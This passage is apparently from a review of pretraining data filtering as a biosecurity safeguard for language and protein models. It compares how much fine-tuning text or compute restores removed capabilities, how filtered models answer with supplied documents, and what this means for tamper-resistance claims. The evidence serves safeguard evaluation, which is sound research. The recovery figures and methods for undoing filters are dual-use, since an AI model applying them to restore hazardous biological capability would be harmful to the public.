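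The test can still miss hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that it would fail if a model stored each hidden fact in a different part of its parameters. For a difficult case, they trained a model to hide some people's birthdays while still giving others. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, but retraining brought it back to 83%. The test also doesn't work for a skill such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with the rest.

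Deeb and Roger tested unlearned models, but their method would also suit filtered ones. If a filtered model stayed near chance on held-out facts after learning many similar ones, that would be good evidence that it had never learned the held-out facts.

### 305 million tokens of hazard papers

O'Brien and colleagues tested relearning more directly. They fine-tuned their models on two passes through the 24,453 hazard papers released with WMDP, a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted the fine-tuning throughout, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps. They describe this as more than a tenfold improvement over safeguards added after pretraining.

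The scores during fine-tuning appear as curves on a chart, and other researchers have described the result differently. Maiwald and colleagues write that recovering the lost performance takes up to 305 million tokens, so they treat this figure as the amount of text needed for recovery rather than the amount the models withstood. Under either interpretation, the filtered models needed far more text to recover than models with earlier safeguards.

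A second experiment used ordinary Wikipedia text instead of the hazard papers. The filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores did not improve, but the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles internal activity on a chosen subject, quickly regained its score. Wikipedia articles could hardly have taught it the specialist biology in the test, so the knowledge must already have been in the model. This is the clearest evidence that the two kinds of model had similarly low scores for different reasons.

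The result is slightly weaker evidence about the filter. The score should stay the same if the knowledge is absent, but it might also stay the same if the knowledge is present and suppressed only on biology questions, since training on general articles might not undo that suppression. Deeb and Roger's design would be a stricter test because it trains on facts of the same kind as those in the test.

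The filter and some of the WMDP questions came from the same hazard papers, so the fine-tuning text in the relearning test contains some of the answers. A rising score would therefore not show that the filter had left hidden knowledge behind. Slow recovery is also more impressive, because the models had been trained on relevant papers twice.

Models often learn little from reading a fact twice. In Gu, Lyu and colleagues' experiments, small models forgot or never stored invented biographies that they had seen thousands of times. Some of the filtered model's resistance to fine-tuning may therefore reflect how inefficiently models of this size learn from papers, regardless of what the filter removed. Fine-tuning the unfiltered model on the same papers would help to test this, because a small gain would mean that even the unfiltered model learns little from them.

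Because it uses the same papers, the relearning test also shares any blind spots of the filter and the benchmark.

### How quickly medical loss recovers

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford measured relearning by loss. They fine-tuned each model on biomedical papers from PubMed and recorded how much text it needed to match the medical loss of an unfiltered model of the same size. Their comparison was RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity on a subject. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the amounts relative to RMU were:

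| Safeguard | Text needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

The paper's main claim is that filtering is ten times more robust than unlearning, but only token removal reaches that level. Models trained with document filtering, which Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues used, needed only 1.5 times as much text to regain the capability as models treated with RMU. That advantage looks much smaller than the order of magnitude reported in Deep Ignorance. The studies differ in subject, filter, unlearning method and measure, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but the size of the advantage in one setting can't be assumed to hold in another.

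Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining compute, whatever the safeguard. The share fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size. The larger models could still need as much fine-tuning text or more, because they had more pretraining. If pretraining triples and the share halves, the amount of fine-tuning rises by half.

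Glarou and Jaggi report absolute amounts for the same medical task. They also tested a method of their own, called suppression, which trains on filtered data but regularly takes a step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss:

| Parameters | Document filter | Token removal | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter with suppression |
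|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression became harder to undo as models grew, but the document filter did not. However, each figure comes from a single pretrained model, and Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker suppression setting at the largest size. They added RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, so their RMU figures are not comparable with Rathi and Radford's.

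All these amounts are tiny compared with the fifth of the corpus that the filter removed, which is around four billion tokens for the largest model. The hazard papers in Deep Ignorance average about 6,200 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers, which can't have replaced all the medicine in the removed text. More probably, the model quickly learned the vocabulary and style of research papers from fine-tuning, and had already learned a fair amount of medicine from the documents that the filter kept. Matching a loss is much easier than answering the questions that the unfiltered model could answer.

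Glarou and Jaggi's other results also depend heavily on the measure used. At the largest size, the model trained with suppression needed nine times as much text as the token-removal model to reach the target on PubMed. But after a longer fine-tuning run of about 16 million tokens, the two models had similar losses on the answers to medical exam questions.

A high loss before fine-tuning is also a poor predictor of how much text a model needs to recover the capability. In one experiment with 113-million-parameter models, two versions of suppression differed only in how the training algorithm kept its running statistics. One raised medical loss by 10.99 and the other by 0.47, but the models needed almost the same amount of text to recover, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as with filtering alone.

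Slow relearning in a suppressed model also doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge. The largest suppressed model needed about 20 times as much text to recover as a model trained on the same filtered corpus without suppression. It can't have known much less medicine than that model, which had never seen the removed documents. The extra training seems to have made medicine harder to learn, which may be just as useful to a developer as a lack of knowledge.

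### Recovery in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues carried out relearning tests on protein language models from which they had filtered viral proteins. They fine-tuned the models on the removed sequences and estimated the computation needed to match an unfiltered model, in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations:

| Parameters | Predicting viral sequences | Predicting effects of viral mutations |
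|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | Less than 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning. Every model recovered its average performance within 1.4 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in pretraining. The most expensive recovery cost less than $80 in chip time. Fine-tuning slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins, but at 650 million parameters that loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral proteins.

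Maiwald and colleagues conclude that larger models need more tokens to recover. Their figures support this from 150 million to 650 million parameters, but the evidence is unclear between the two largest sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token as the smaller one. Dividing its range by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, which overlaps the smaller model's range, so the extra computation may come entirely from the model's size.

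Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, raised its correlation with results for viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model without fine-tuning. But the unfiltered model also improved when fine-tuned on the same data, and it stayed 0.091 ahead. These figures imply an original gap of about 0.116, so fine-tuning both models closed only about a fifth of it.

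The gain probably came from the model becoming better at predicting mutations in general. It is unlikely to have come from hidden knowledge of viruses, since the filter had removed viral proteins and their close relatives. This supports Deeb and Roger's decision to test only independent facts. When the target is a skill, the filtered model may improve on held-out problems through practice, so it is fairer to measure what is still missing by comparing it with an unfiltered model that had the same practice.

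### How much relearning a filter should require

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms. Someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands, at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the Deep Ignorance fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 if the data were already at hand. Training each filtered model cost roughly $100,000, so the price of computation alone would do little to stop someone from undoing that work.

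Filtering alone can also provide only limited resistance. Even a perfect filter can only leave a model completely ignorant of the subject, and the model then needs only as much text to learn it as any other model that has never seen it. That may not be much for a rare subject. The narrowest filter in Deep Ignorance removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, or nearly five billion tokens if those documents were of average length, and many of them were probably harmless. The relearning test used about 6% as many tokens. No filter could meet a standard that required it to withstand many times more hazardous text than the original corpus contained.

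O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle may be getting good data. They note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and suggest that collecting suitable text could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble than WMDP's relatively harmless papers. But the $200,000 also paid for thousands of expert-written questions, which aren't needed for fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues say the relationship between the effort spent on such a dataset and its effect on a model is not well understood.

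How hard it is to restore a filtered capability also varies by subject. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so Maiwald and colleagues didn't include the cost of finding them in their estimate. They see their results as a reason to control access to some biological data, because their models needed sequences from a viral family to predict that family well. Filtering a model's training data achieves less if anyone can download the removed data and train the model on it.

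A failed attempt to restore a capability doesn't prove that other attempts would fail. If 305 million tokens of hazard papers don't bring a score back, different text or a better-tuned procedure might still do it with fewer tokens. Deeb and Roger, for example, tested a model designed to resist fine-tuning. They searched more widely than usual for settings that worked, and got accuracy as high as they did by fine-tuning the original model. A successful attempt is more informative because it proves that the amount of text used was enough.

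O'Brien and colleagues accept that their tests give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists testing under realistic tampering among the unsolved problems. Until it is solved, anyone who calls a filter "tamper-resistant" needs to state what kind of text the testers used and how much, how they measured recovery, and how hard they tried to restore the capability.

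### Answers supplied in the prompt

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, whereas a document in the prompt gives the model information for a single conversation. To test the effect of such documents, O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 abstracts from the hazard papers. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question for each abstract. They instructed it to write questions that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it. Each model then answered the questions with and without the abstracts.

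The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, as did the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them worse at answering biology questions, even with the answer in the prompt. None of the safeguards tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

Comparing scores with and without a relevant passage in the prompt separates a model's stored knowledge from its ability to use supplied knowledge. In an invented example, an unfiltered model scores 48% without the passage and 90% with it, while a filtered model scores 32% and 87%. The passage shrinks the gap between the models from 16 points to 3. The filtered model has lost facts but kept nearly all its ability to read about them, as expected if reading comprehension comes mainly from the rest of the corpus.

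People disagree about whether it counts against a filter when the capability returns with documents in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. On this view, a filter succeeds if the model can't supply the information itself. The ability to read supplied text may even be useful to a company that runs its own model. The company could train one filtered model for everyone and give trusted researchers access to a separate database of sensitive papers.

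The opposing view is that someone who has found a technical paper may still need help to understand it, combine it with others or work out why a procedure failed. A capable model with a search tool could offer that help even if a filter had removed the subject from its training data. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this as a limit of filtering and recommends several layers of defence. Jerry Wei's doubts about filtering at Anthropic also rested partly on the expectation that models will do more of their own research.

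Rathi and Radford also expect that very capable models might learn a removed subject from a few examples in the prompt. They still think filtering would help, because the model would have to reason about the subject at length in its written output, giving a monitoring classifier more to detect. That protection is unavailable when people run the model on their own computers, where no company can watch its output.

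The open-book test in Deep Ignorance can't settle the disagreement, because its questions were meant to be trivial with the abstract. The results show that a filtered model can look up an answer, but not whether it could follow a full paper that assumes years of specialist training. Without that background, a model might misread terms or fail to notice a missing step. A harder test would supply documents that contain necessary information but not the answer, and ask both the filtered and unfiltered models to explain or combine them. If the filtered model did much worse, the filter would have weakened more than recall. If it did about as well, the case for relying on other safeguards would be stronger.
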